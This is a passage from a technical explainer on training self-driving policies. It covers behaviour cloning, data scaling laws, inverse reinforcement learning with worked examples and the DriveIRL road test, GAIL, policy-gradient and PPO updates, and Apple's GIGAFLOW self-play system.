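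The recipe withholds speed and target points at first because the network can rely on them instead of the scene. In the first stage, the network receives neither and learns only perception, by marking out the road and the objects on it. The second stage adds a planner that receives the speed but still no target points, so at a fork the network has to use the scene. Because human drivers took both branches there, the recipe uses a diffusion planner, which can commit to one of them.

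Training introduces the target points in the third stage, with the perception part frozen, and drops each point with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 75% of the samples ($0.91^3$), so the planner can't rely on them.

With the same computing budget, this order worked better than giving the planner target points from the start. The finished policy also beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator, although Alpamayo 1 had trained on 80,000 hours of driving. That result is only weak evidence for the three stages, because the models differ in almost everything else. Training also restricts the planner's access to speed less than its access to target points. The planner has the speed from the second stage onwards and could still rely on it, although the earlier camera frame gives it another way to judge motion.

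### What more data buys

For the fit to recorded driving, the answer is fairly settled. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. As the computing budget $C$ grew, the best achievable loss followed

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

with $b$ negative. The constant $L_\infty$ is loss that no further scaling removes. One reading is that it measures how much human driving varies, like the 0.61 at the stop sign, though Baniodeh and colleagues also list duller explanations such as repeated data and gaps in what the perception system passes on.

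*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study at NVIDIA, using 16 to 8,192 hours of camera data. The error kept falling as data was added, but slowly. The paper estimates that improving on the largest dataset's result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5% about 273,000 more. A bigger image network reached the same error with roughly 3,000 hours instead of 8,192, so part of the apparent need for data was due to the smaller network's limited capacity.

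It is less clear whether more data makes the car drive better. In closed-loop tests on two simulated highway scenarios, Naumann and colleagues' cars went further before leaving the road as the data increased to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km between failures. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that closed-loop driving does not improve indefinitely with data. Jeon and colleagues' cloned policy stopped improving after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, which is only 50 hours.

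Baniodeh and colleagues, however, found that closed-loop failures kept falling as a power law. Their setting was easier in some ways. The policy received object positions instead of images, so it didn't have to handle rendered scenes after training on real ones. At every step, it sampled 128 possible futures and chose one close to the consensus. They also enlarged the models along with the data. These differences make it plausible that scale helps closed-loop driving when perception isn't the bottleneck, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

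A simulated drive counts as a failure if the policy causes a collision or makes significantly more or less progress than the human did. A policy that stopped fully where the human rolled through could fail by falling behind. The curve therefore shows the models becoming more like the recorded drivers, but it doesn't measure whether they follow traffic law.

### What the recordings leave out, and what they contain

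In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8% of the driving is lane keeping, 5.2% is turns and 3% is lane changes. Yang and colleagues note that recoveries are scarce because competent drivers seldom get into trouble. A clone therefore sees few examples of how to return to the middle of the lane after drifting. Waymo's choice of safety drivers probably improves the examples but makes recoveries even scarcer.

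Policies can also handle unusual objects poorly. The Fail2Drive benchmark, summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, pairs familiar CARLA routes with versions that contain new obstacles. Leading policies had memorised how to avoid the obstacles in their training data and ignored new ones.

Copying hours of ordinary human driving may also be an inefficient way to learn basic competence. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that adding only 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving to self-play made simulated drivers much more compatible with people.

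Human recordings also contain speeding and rolling stops, and the cloning objective trains the policy to copy these like any other behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) warns that a learner can take over an imperfect expert's errors, particularly in unusual situations. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports a reinforcement-learning policy that outscored the replayed human drives on all three test sets of the nuPlan benchmark. The score combines speed-limit compliance with many other measures, so it doesn't show how often the human drivers broke the law.

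Developers could delete the recordings of violations. At the stop sign, removing the 70% who rolled through would leave only drivers who stopped, and a perfect clone would then always stop there. But developers would first have to detect the violations, which for speeding means knowing the limit on every stretch of road. A strict filter would also delete the recording of a driver who crossed a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, leaving the clone with no example of how to handle that situation.

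## Inferring a reward from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could help a car get round the broken-down lorry even if no recorded driver did so, because it estimates the trade-offs behind the drivers' choices. If the inferred reward penalises waiting more than briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, a policy trained on that reward can pass the lorry.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding the missing reward in a Markov decision process from observed behaviour that is optimal in it. They called the main difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every way of driving equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.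 They also preferred simple rewards and, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, used a penalty to keep the reward at zero in all but a few states.

### Matching the driver's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their main example. Both could drive, but neither believed he could write down a reward for driving well. It is easy to list what matters, such as following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Choosing the weights is harder. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1, with unknown weights $w$:

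$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

A policy's *feature expectations* are its average discounted feature totals over a drive:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

The expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same totals $\mu(\pi)$ earn the same return whatever the weights $w$ are, and if their totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, their returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ for any $w$ of length 1 or less. A learner can therefore do as well as the human driver by matching the driver's totals, without finding out what the driver wanted.

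The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its totals. It then finds the weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. The final driver can be a mixture that picks one policy from the list at random at the start of each drive.

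A policy can match a human's average feature values and still drive very differently. Suppose a human always passes parked cars with a clearance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A mixture of policies that passes at 1.0 on half its drives and at 0, scraping the cars, on the other half has the same average, so the two score equally under a reward that is linear in clearance. The designer has to notice this and add a separate feature for contact.

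Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where it learned several driving styles from demonstrations, including one that preferred the right lane but avoided collisions. The learned drivers followed the intended styles, with some unnecessary lane changes. Matching the average time spent in each lane doesn't by itself discourage switching back and forth. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the driver's actual reward, and their guarantee covers only the environment in which the human drove.

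### Making the driver's choice probable

Human drivers are inconsistent, and a margin method requires the demonstration to beat every alternative. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, name this as a reason why researchers turned to probabilistic methods. The most influential comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). It gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

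$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{r(\tau')}}.$$

This is the softmax again, with rewards in place of a network's raw outputs. Many distributions over trajectories match the human's average features. This one has the "maximum entropy", meaning it is the most spread out, so using it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

If the reward is $r(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau)$, where $f(\tau)$ lists the trajectory's features, training raises the log-probability of the trajectory $\tau^*$ that the human took. The gradient is

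$$\nabla_w \log P(\tau^*) = f(\tau^*) - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f(\tau),$$

the human's features minus the features that the model currently expects. When this difference averages to zero over the demonstrations, the model has matched the human's features.

Suppose a car is passing a cyclist and has three candidate trajectories, with these values for progress and clearance:

- slow and wide: (0.4, 1.0)
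- medium: (0.7, 0.6)
- fast and close: (1.0, 0.1)

The human chooses the first candidate. With both weights at zero, each candidate has a probability of one third, so the expected progress is 0.70 and the expected clearance is 0.57. The gradient is $(0.4 - 0.70,\ 1.0 - 0.57)$, and with a step size of 1 the weights become about $(-0.30, 0.43)$. The three rewards are now 0.31, 0.05 and −0.26, which gives probabilities of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24.

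The update from one demonstration has made the human's choice more probable, as intended, but it has also made the weight on progress negative. The model now penalises progress, although the human probably just disliked passing close to a cyclist. On an empty road, where all three candidates have a clearance of 1.0, the model gives the slowest one the highest probability, 0.36. Repeating the same demonstration lowers the weight further each time, because the human chose the candidate with the least progress.

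A second demonstration that separates the two features corrects the mistake. Suppose the human takes the fastest candidate on the empty road. If training starts again from zero and adds the gradients from both demonstrations, their contributions to the progress weight cancel in the first update, and the second update raises the weight from zero to 0.04. IRL therefore depends more on the variety of the recordings than on their number. In ordinary traffic, slow driving and wide clearance often occur together.

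A reward inferred from human driving can still favour breaking the law. If 70% of recorded drivers rolled through a stop sign, the model fits the recordings best when the reward for rolling through is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the reward for stopping. A planner that picks the action with the highest reward then rolls through every time. If the reward uses features that all stop signs share, the planner also rolls through stop signs where nobody recorded any driving.

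With a fixed list of candidates, inverse reinforcement learning uses the same negative log-likelihood loss as cloning. Unlike cloning, it learns a weight on clearance that applies wherever the car can measure clearance, so what the model learns about passing one cyclist affects how it passes the next. Much of this difference would disappear if the reward were a flexible network with unrestricted inputs.

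The original method sums over every possible trajectory rather than a short list. Rawat and Rust describe how a later version computes the expected features in two passes. A backward pass calculates the value of each state under the current weights, and a forward pass calculates how often the resulting policy visits each state. Both passes require a manageable number of states and known probabilities for what happens next. A road network meets these requirements fairly well. Ziebart and colleagues learned route preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis, and according to Rawat and Rust, the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths. Steering through traffic involves far too many states for this approach, so driving researchers usually approximate the sum with a sample of trajectories.

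### Many rewards, one behaviour

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described remains even with unlimited recordings of the same roads. Rawat and Rust give a whole family of rewards that produce exactly the same policy. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. The car collects the value of $h$, on average and with discounting, when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole drive only the starting state's value remains, and no action can change that.

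The equivalence depends on the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which describe how the world responds to the car. For example, a car approaching a red light can brake early or late. Under the first reward, it loses 1 point for the time lost by braking early and 10 points for ending up over the stop line. On a dry road both manoeuvres stop the car before the line, so late braking is better. The second reward has the same 1-point penalty for early braking but no penalty for ending up over the line. It belongs to the family above, with $h = -10$ beyond the line and 0 elsewhere, and on a dry road it produces the same driving.

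Suppose late braking overshoots the line half the time on an icy road. Ignoring discounting, the first reward now gives late braking −5 and early braking −1, so the car brakes early. The second still gives late braking 0 and early braking −1, so the car brakes late and slides over the line at about half of red lights. Tests on held-out dry-road recordings could not have revealed this difference.

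Inferring a reward always has a trivial solution. Rawat and Rust note that the logarithm of the observed policy, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is itself a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. A good clone of the driver's policy therefore already gives a reward that fits, but this reward adds no information to the clone. So a close fit to human driving is poor evidence that an inferred reward is the right one.

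Recordings from different conditions can narrow the set of possible rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the same actions have sufficiently different effects in each. In the braking example, drivers who brake early on ice would rule out the second reward. But the driver has to want the same things in both environments, and the analyst has to know what the driver expected to happen. Otherwise, the analyst can't distinguish a driver who brakes late because they underestimate the ice from one who doesn't mind crossing the line.

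Another approach fixes some rewards in advance, for example by assuming the value of one action in every state. This yields a unique answer, but Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the recorded behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when conditions change. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so not every use of IRL needs the true reward.

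Without further information, developers still have to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups. Most pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, which works if the choice is lucky. Others minimise the loss under the worst reward that fits, which can be too conservative and slow to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the rewards that fit, and they derive a formula for the centre of a bounded part of that set. They also show that some policies start out more likely than others even when all rewards between −1 and 1 are treated as equally likely. Their work covers small, finite problems and numerical simulations, which are much simpler than driving.

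*Bayesian* IRL infers a probability distribution over plausible rewards. It starts with a prior $p(r)$ and updates it with the demonstrations $D$, so that $p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r)$. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that makes this practical for larger problems. In 100 small grid worlds with five short demonstrations each, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. Those of an earlier scalable method contained it only 52% of the time, so the earlier method was badly overconfident.

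Bajgar and colleagues also used the uncertainty about the reward to train a cautious policy, meant to do well under the worst tenth of plausible rewards. This policy was not clearly more robust. It scored 49.7 on that measure, against 49.0 for the ordinary policy, a difference well within the error, and it did slightly worse under the true reward. In a simple highway simulator, their method needed fewer demonstrations than other methods to reach the expert's level, but the others had caught up by three demonstrations. The uncertainty may be more useful for deciding where to collect more driving. In the grid worlds, demonstrations chosen this way were nearly as informative as those chosen with a much slower reference method.

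Most of this theory assumes that the reward model can describe what drivers care about. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig fitted maximum-entropy rewards to human lane changes on highways in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (2023), and got better results after adding a feature for how unpredictable the surrounding cars were. Without that feature, drivers' caution around unpredictable cars would have had to be explained by something else in the model, such as distance.

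Irrelevant features can also keep a learned reward from reproducing the demonstrated driving. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulated test with two drivers. The "lawful" driver's most distinctive rule is not to speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver's is not to speed near police cars. An existing method, MMPBoost, learned a reward from each driver, but the policy trained on the lawful driver's reward still sped in the right lane, and the one trained on the outlaw's reward often sped near police cars. The paper's explanation is that MMPBoost can build new features but isn't designed to discard unhelpful ones.

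### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

For years, most IRL for driving stayed in simulators. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, for example, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues obtained collision-free driving and human-like lane changes in simulation. In 2022, the self-driving company Motional used an inferred reward to control a real car. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first learning-based planner to drive in dense urban traffic using IRL.

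DriveIRL receives a detailed map, a route and a list of detected road users, so it doesn't process camera images itself. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories in a typical scene. These follow the route with constant accelerations from −5.0 m/s² (hard braking) to 1.5 m/s², and lead back towards the lane centre if the car has drifted.

A safety filter then removes candidates that could lead to a collision. It simulates the car following each candidate for one second and then braking firmly, while every other vehicle brakes hard. If the gap to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 m, the filter rejects the candidate.

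The learned part is the scorer, a network with about 88,700 weights. It gives each of six groups of features a score, multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up. Training uses the maximum-entropy formula over the candidates, with extra emphasis on scenes where the human's choice still has a low probability. An attention layer makes each group's score depend on the other groups as well, so even though the last step is a weighted sum, an engineer can't read off a fixed penalty for, say, one metre less clearance.

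The human's exact path is rarely among the candidates, so the training target is the nearest candidate that passes the filter. When Phan-Minh and colleagues used the human's exact path instead, the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.553. When they allowed unsafe candidates as targets, the collision measure rose from 0.001 to 0.036. The scorer therefore learns some of its caution from the hand-written filter rather than from human driving, even when the car later runs without the filter.

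The data consisted of 182,032 scenes of skilled drivers in central Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, for a total of about 556 hours. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic, so they removed scenes with lane changes or large departures from the lane. Of the remaining scenes, 89.6% were straight driving. The scorer had to learn when to speed up and slow down, while the generator and the route largely determined the steering.

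To find out which features mattered, they retrained the scorer with one group of features removed at a time and ran 1,000 recorded scenes in closed loop, while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. Higher values are better for safety and comfort, and lower values for collisions and tailgating. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Feature group removed | Safety | Comfort | Collisions | Tailgating |
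|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Gap to and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Maximum jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Continuity with past motion | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Closeness to the speed limit | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

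Phan-Minh and colleagues conclude that all six groups are important. The evidence is strong for time to collision, whose removal raised the collision measure from 0.001 to 0.055, and for continuity with past motion, which mattered most for comfort. The evidence is weaker for sideways acceleration, whose removal barely changed safety and slightly reduced tailgating. There is probably little to learn about sideways movement from a dataset without lane changes.

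The speed limit is the only traffic rule directly included in the features, and the scorer learns how closely the demonstrators kept to it. No feature describes a traffic light, so the scorer cannot directly learn a preference about red and green.

On the separate test scenes, Phan-Minh and colleagues compared DriveIRL with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard hand-written formula for following the vehicle ahead. Without its safety filter, DriveIRL's inferred reward made the car drive more like a person, with an error from the human path of 2.35 against 4.48 for the formula. It was only slightly safer, with a collision measure of 0.003 against 0.005. The formula was more comfortable, at 0.898 against 0.830, and made the same progress. Adding the filter reduced DriveIRL's collision measure to 0.001 and cut tailgating from 0.017 to 0.006.

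The road test took place on the Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. The car encountered aggressive cut-ins, abrupt braking and busy hotel drop-off zones. Without the safety filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of the 11 miles. The operator took over where the test rules required it and twice more because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. The system was not intended to handle construction zones, bus stops or giving way to emergency vehicles.

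In both runs the car drove itself for about 80% of the distance. The filter may have prevented the undesired behaviour, but the test is too short to tell. At the first run's rate of two such takeovers in 8.8 miles, a 6.9-mile run would have none about one time in five by chance. The test showed that a reward inferred from people could control a car in heavy traffic for several miles. It provides very little evidence about rare events, and none about lane changes, since the training data contained no lane changes.

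### What has followed

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues still cited DriveIRL as the example of IRL on vehicles in heavy real-world traffic. They also pointed out that applied systems, including DriveIRL, generally learn a single best estimate of the reward. A single estimate does not show which other rewards would have fitted the same recordings.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied IRL to route planning rather than car control. It inferred travellers' route preferences on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. Rawat and Rust report that the model had 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. They know of no larger published use of IRL in the real world. Route choice suits the method because the map is known and one driver seldom affects conditions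 on a road segment.

Another use is to infer the preferences of *other* drivers, so that the ego vehicle can predict what they will do. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, describe each driver by a *social value orientation*, an idea from psychology. It is an angle $\alpha$ that weighs the driver's own reward against that of the people around:

$$R_\alpha = R_{\text{own}} \cos\alpha + R_{\text{others}} \sin\alpha.$$

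At an angle α of 0° the driver is purely selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. Suppose letting a car merge lowers a driver's own reward by 1 point and raises the others' by 2. The driver gains from giving way only if $2\sin\alpha > \cos\alpha$, which means α is above about 27°. Giving way is therefore evidence that the driver's angle is in that range. Zhou and colleagues use each driver's recent movements to update a probability distribution over the angle. They then give the estimate to a diffusion model, along with the ego vehicle's planned path, to predict where the other car will go.

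Their predictions were more accurate than those of the best competing method they tested. Five seconds ahead, the error was 2.85 m instead of 3.33 m on one set of American highway recordings, and 1.04 m instead of 1.75 m on a German set. Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that both the inferred angle and the planned path contributed.

The angle can improve predictions without measuring how considerate a driver is. In the merge that Zhou and colleagues examine in detail, a car at 16 m/s moves into a lane where another car is travelling at about 7 m/s. The estimate for the slower car rises towards 135°, which they interpret as strong altruism. But at that angle the formula counts the driver's own benefit as a loss. The car was also already slow when the scene began, so its driver may have been stuck in traffic, which can produce the same trajectory as patience.

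*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, does without a list of features. It trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the human's state-action pairs from the policy's. The discriminator's output $D(s,a)$ is close to 1 for pairs that look human and close to 0 for pairs that look like the policy's. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy with $\log D(s,a)$ as its reward, and the two networks take turns improving. Rawat and Rust give the ideal discriminator as

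$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the human and the policy visit a state and take an action there. If the human does something three times as often as the policy, $D^*$ is 0.75, and the policy gets a higher reward for doing it more.

GAIL helps with the drift that affects cloned policies. The policy drives in a simulator during training, so if it drifts towards the kerb, the discriminator can classify those positions as unlike human driving. In highway simulations, GAIL has produced policies that stay under control over long periods and reproduce human behaviour such as lane-change rates.

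However, the resulting reward is of little use elsewhere. Once the policy matches the human, $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer favours any action. Before that point, the reward depends on how the training environment responds to actions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot trained with GAIL failed completely after researchers disabled two of its legs. A variant called AIRL separates out the part of the reward that depends on the environment, and the robot learned a new way to crawl using AIRL's reward. But AIRL's guarantee holds only if each action has a predictable result and the reward depends only on the state. Other drivers are unpredictable, which violates the first condition, and a reward that penalises harsh braking violates the second because it depends on the action.

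Some methods now called IRL don't infer what people want. *IRL-VLA* (2025) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and language into driving actions. The model first copies human driving, then improves by reinforcement learning against a learned *reward world model*, which avoids running a full simulator. The reward model learns to predict the scores that the NAVSIM benchmark gives to trajectories, though it could in principle learn from people's demonstrations or their comparisons between drives. NAVSIM's developers wrote the scoring formula by hand, so this is not IRL in the strict sense. The trained policy was a runner-up in the 2025 NAVSIM challenge with a score of 45.0, which measures how well it learned to satisfy that formula.

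## Learning to drive from a written reward

Developers can also use a hand-written score like NAVSIM's to train a policy from scratch, without recordings of people driving. The policy tries actions in a simulator, the reward scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The reward doesn't indicate which action would have been better, so the policy has to find good actions by chance, and it crashes many times before it drives well.

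### Fifty drives past one pedestrian

The *policy gradient* gives the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that the expected return $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big], \qquad A_t = G_t - V(o_t).$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $V(o_t)$ is the return the policy can expect from that step. A second network, the *critic*, estimates $V(o_t)$. The difference $A_t = G_t - V(o_t)$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the return was than expected. Behaviour cloning raises the log-probability of every recorded action with equal weight, whereas the policy gradient weights each action by its advantage and so lowers the probability of actions that turned out worse than expected.

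In a simplified version of the earlier scene with the half-hidden pedestrian, the policy can only brake or go on. It brakes with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the network's output, and $p$ starts at 0.20. The reward is −3 for braking. For going on, it is 0 if the pedestrian stays put and −60 if the pedestrian steps out, which happens one time in ten. The simulator runs the scene 50 times, and the outcomes happen to match these probabilities exactly. The average return is −5.4, which stands in for the critic's estimate. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p = 0.8$ for braking and $-p = -0.2$ for going on.

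| Outcome | Drives | Return | Advantage | Total push on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 10 | −3 | +2.4 | +19.2 |
| Went on, nobody stepped out | 36 | 0 | +5.4 | −38.9 |
| Went on, hit the pedestrian | 4 | −60 | −54.6 | +43.7 |

The pushes add up to 24, an average of 0.48 per drive. With a step size of 0.5, $z$ rises by 0.24, which raises the probability of braking from 0.20 to 0.24.

In 36 of the 50 drives, going on was rewarded, which pushed the policy in the wrong direction, away from braking. The update favoured braking only because of the four collisions. A batch of ten drives with eight that go on has a 43% chance of containing no collision, and the same update would then cut the probability of braking to 0.16. The policy needs a very large number of drives to learn about a rare danger.

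Simulated drives take time to produce, so developers like to take several steps on each batch. But the batch came from the old policy, and it becomes a worse guide as the new policy moves away from the old one. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how far one batch can move the policy. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)},$$

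where the clip function keeps the ratio $\rho_t$ between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, raising it further earns nothing more, and the same holds for lowering a bad action by more than 20%.

Without the clip, repeated steps on the same 50 drives would push the policy towards braking every time. Always braking is right here, but a batch without a collision would push the policy just as far towards never braking. With the clip, the objective for these 50 drives peaks when the probability of braking reaches 0.36 and the probability of going on has fallen by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64. Raising the braking probability further requires collecting new drives with the updated policy.

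### Traffic made of copies

A simulator also needs other road users. In *self-play*, copies of the policy control them. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the traffic improves as the policy does. Early on, the copies leave the road or crash, and there is little to learn beyond staying in lane. Once they can drive, they reach the same junctions at the same time and compete for the same gaps. Each car also contributes training data, so a scene with 100 cars yields 100 times as much as a scene with one learner.

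Training doesn't teach the copies to cause crashes, since each of them also loses points in a collision. As a result, a policy can come to depend on others giving way, which is one of the failures Sisask and colleagues found in the policies they trained for the city of Tartu.

Self-play needs a very fast simulator. According to Wu and colleagues, simulators that render camera images produce only tens of frames per second. At 50 steps per second, one such simulator would take over 600 years to produce a trillion steps, the number used in the largest experiment described below. Self-play simulators therefore represent a car as a rectangle with a position and a speed, and the road as a set of lines or points. The policy network can then be small, which saves time because it has to run at every step for every car. EMERGE Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0* trains policies to near-perfect scores on 10,000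 recorded scenarios in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with 24 hours in earlier work.

### GIGAFLOW

An Apple experiment made self-play a serious option for driving in February 2025. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called GIGAFLOW over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. Training took a trillion steps and under ten days on eight GPUs. At their estimate of less than \$5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than \$8,000.

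The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They drove in eight artificial towns from CARLA, which had 136 km of road in total. The simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored these towns. Each road user had to reach a random destination, and every 0.3 seconds it chose one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk.

The main terms of the reward were these, with the coefficient $\alpha$ drawn at random for each road user at the start of each episode:

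| Term | Reward | Range of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | none |
| Collision | $-(\alpha + 0.1 \times \text{speed in m/s})$ | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Discomfort | $-\alpha$ for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | scaled by $\alpha$: small reward for staying parallel to the lane, penalty for facing oncoming traffic | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
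| Reversing | $-\alpha$ per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | $-\alpha$ for crossing the stop line | randomised |

A car with the lowest collision coefficient loses 1 point for hitting something at 10 m/s, the same amount it gains for reaching one waypoint, while a car with the highest coefficient loses 4. The training traffic therefore contained both reckless and cautious drivers, and no driver could see another's coefficients or destination. To discourage drivers from relying on others to cooperate, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had up to 5% of road users occasionally go blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

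The red-light term penalizes the policy for running a red light. Because the discount factor makes later goals worth less, a long enough wait can reduce the total discounted reward by more than the penalty does, and the policy then scores better by driving through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by capping red lights at ten seconds during training. They found that the policy also waited at the much longer lights in the benchmarks, although the reward doesn't guarantee this.

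Most driving is uneventful, so the critic predicts it well, the advantage is close to zero and the update has almost no effect. GIGAFLOW threw away every step whose advantage was below 1% of a running maximum. This removed about 80% of the data and raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. The filter also seems to have improved the driving. In a smaller training run without it, the policy levelled off at a lower score on a CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

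Some skills appeared only late in training. After 100 million training steps, cars crashed in a test where several highway lanes merge into one. After a billion, they could not cross several lanes. After 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, each set by a system built for that benchmark. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians walking into the car, and two to other cars running red lights. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They were judging their own system, although they published videos of the incidents. The nuPlan result is poor evidence of lawful driving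 because, as they point out, running a red light can improve the score there, whereas CARLA penalises it nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

In the best-known result, GIGAFLOW drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. But in the GIGAFLOW test, every car ran the same policy with coefficients chosen for safety. The researchers also removed noise from the cars' movements, let the policy act 15 times a second, and made other vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side.

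The Waymax result suggests how much the other drivers matter. Its scenarios last eight seconds each, about 98 hours in total, so five at-fault collisions amount to one every 20 hours. Among copies of the same policy, the rate was one incident every seventeen and a half years, or about 153,000 hours. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Waymax's short scenes are full of interactions and some of its simulated cars swerve into others. Still, the 3 million km mainly measure how well careful copies of one policy drive among each other.

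### One network, many drivers

GIGAFLOW's network receives its reward coefficients as inputs, which is called *reward conditioning*. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid o, c)$, where $c$ is the list of coefficients. In the brake-or-go example, a collision penalty of 60 makes braking the better choice, since going on loses 6 points on average and braking loses 3. With a penalty of 20, going on is better because it loses only 2. A network trained on one penalty learns only one of these behaviours. If the penalty varies during training and is also an input, the same weights can learn to brake when it is above 30 and go on when it is below.

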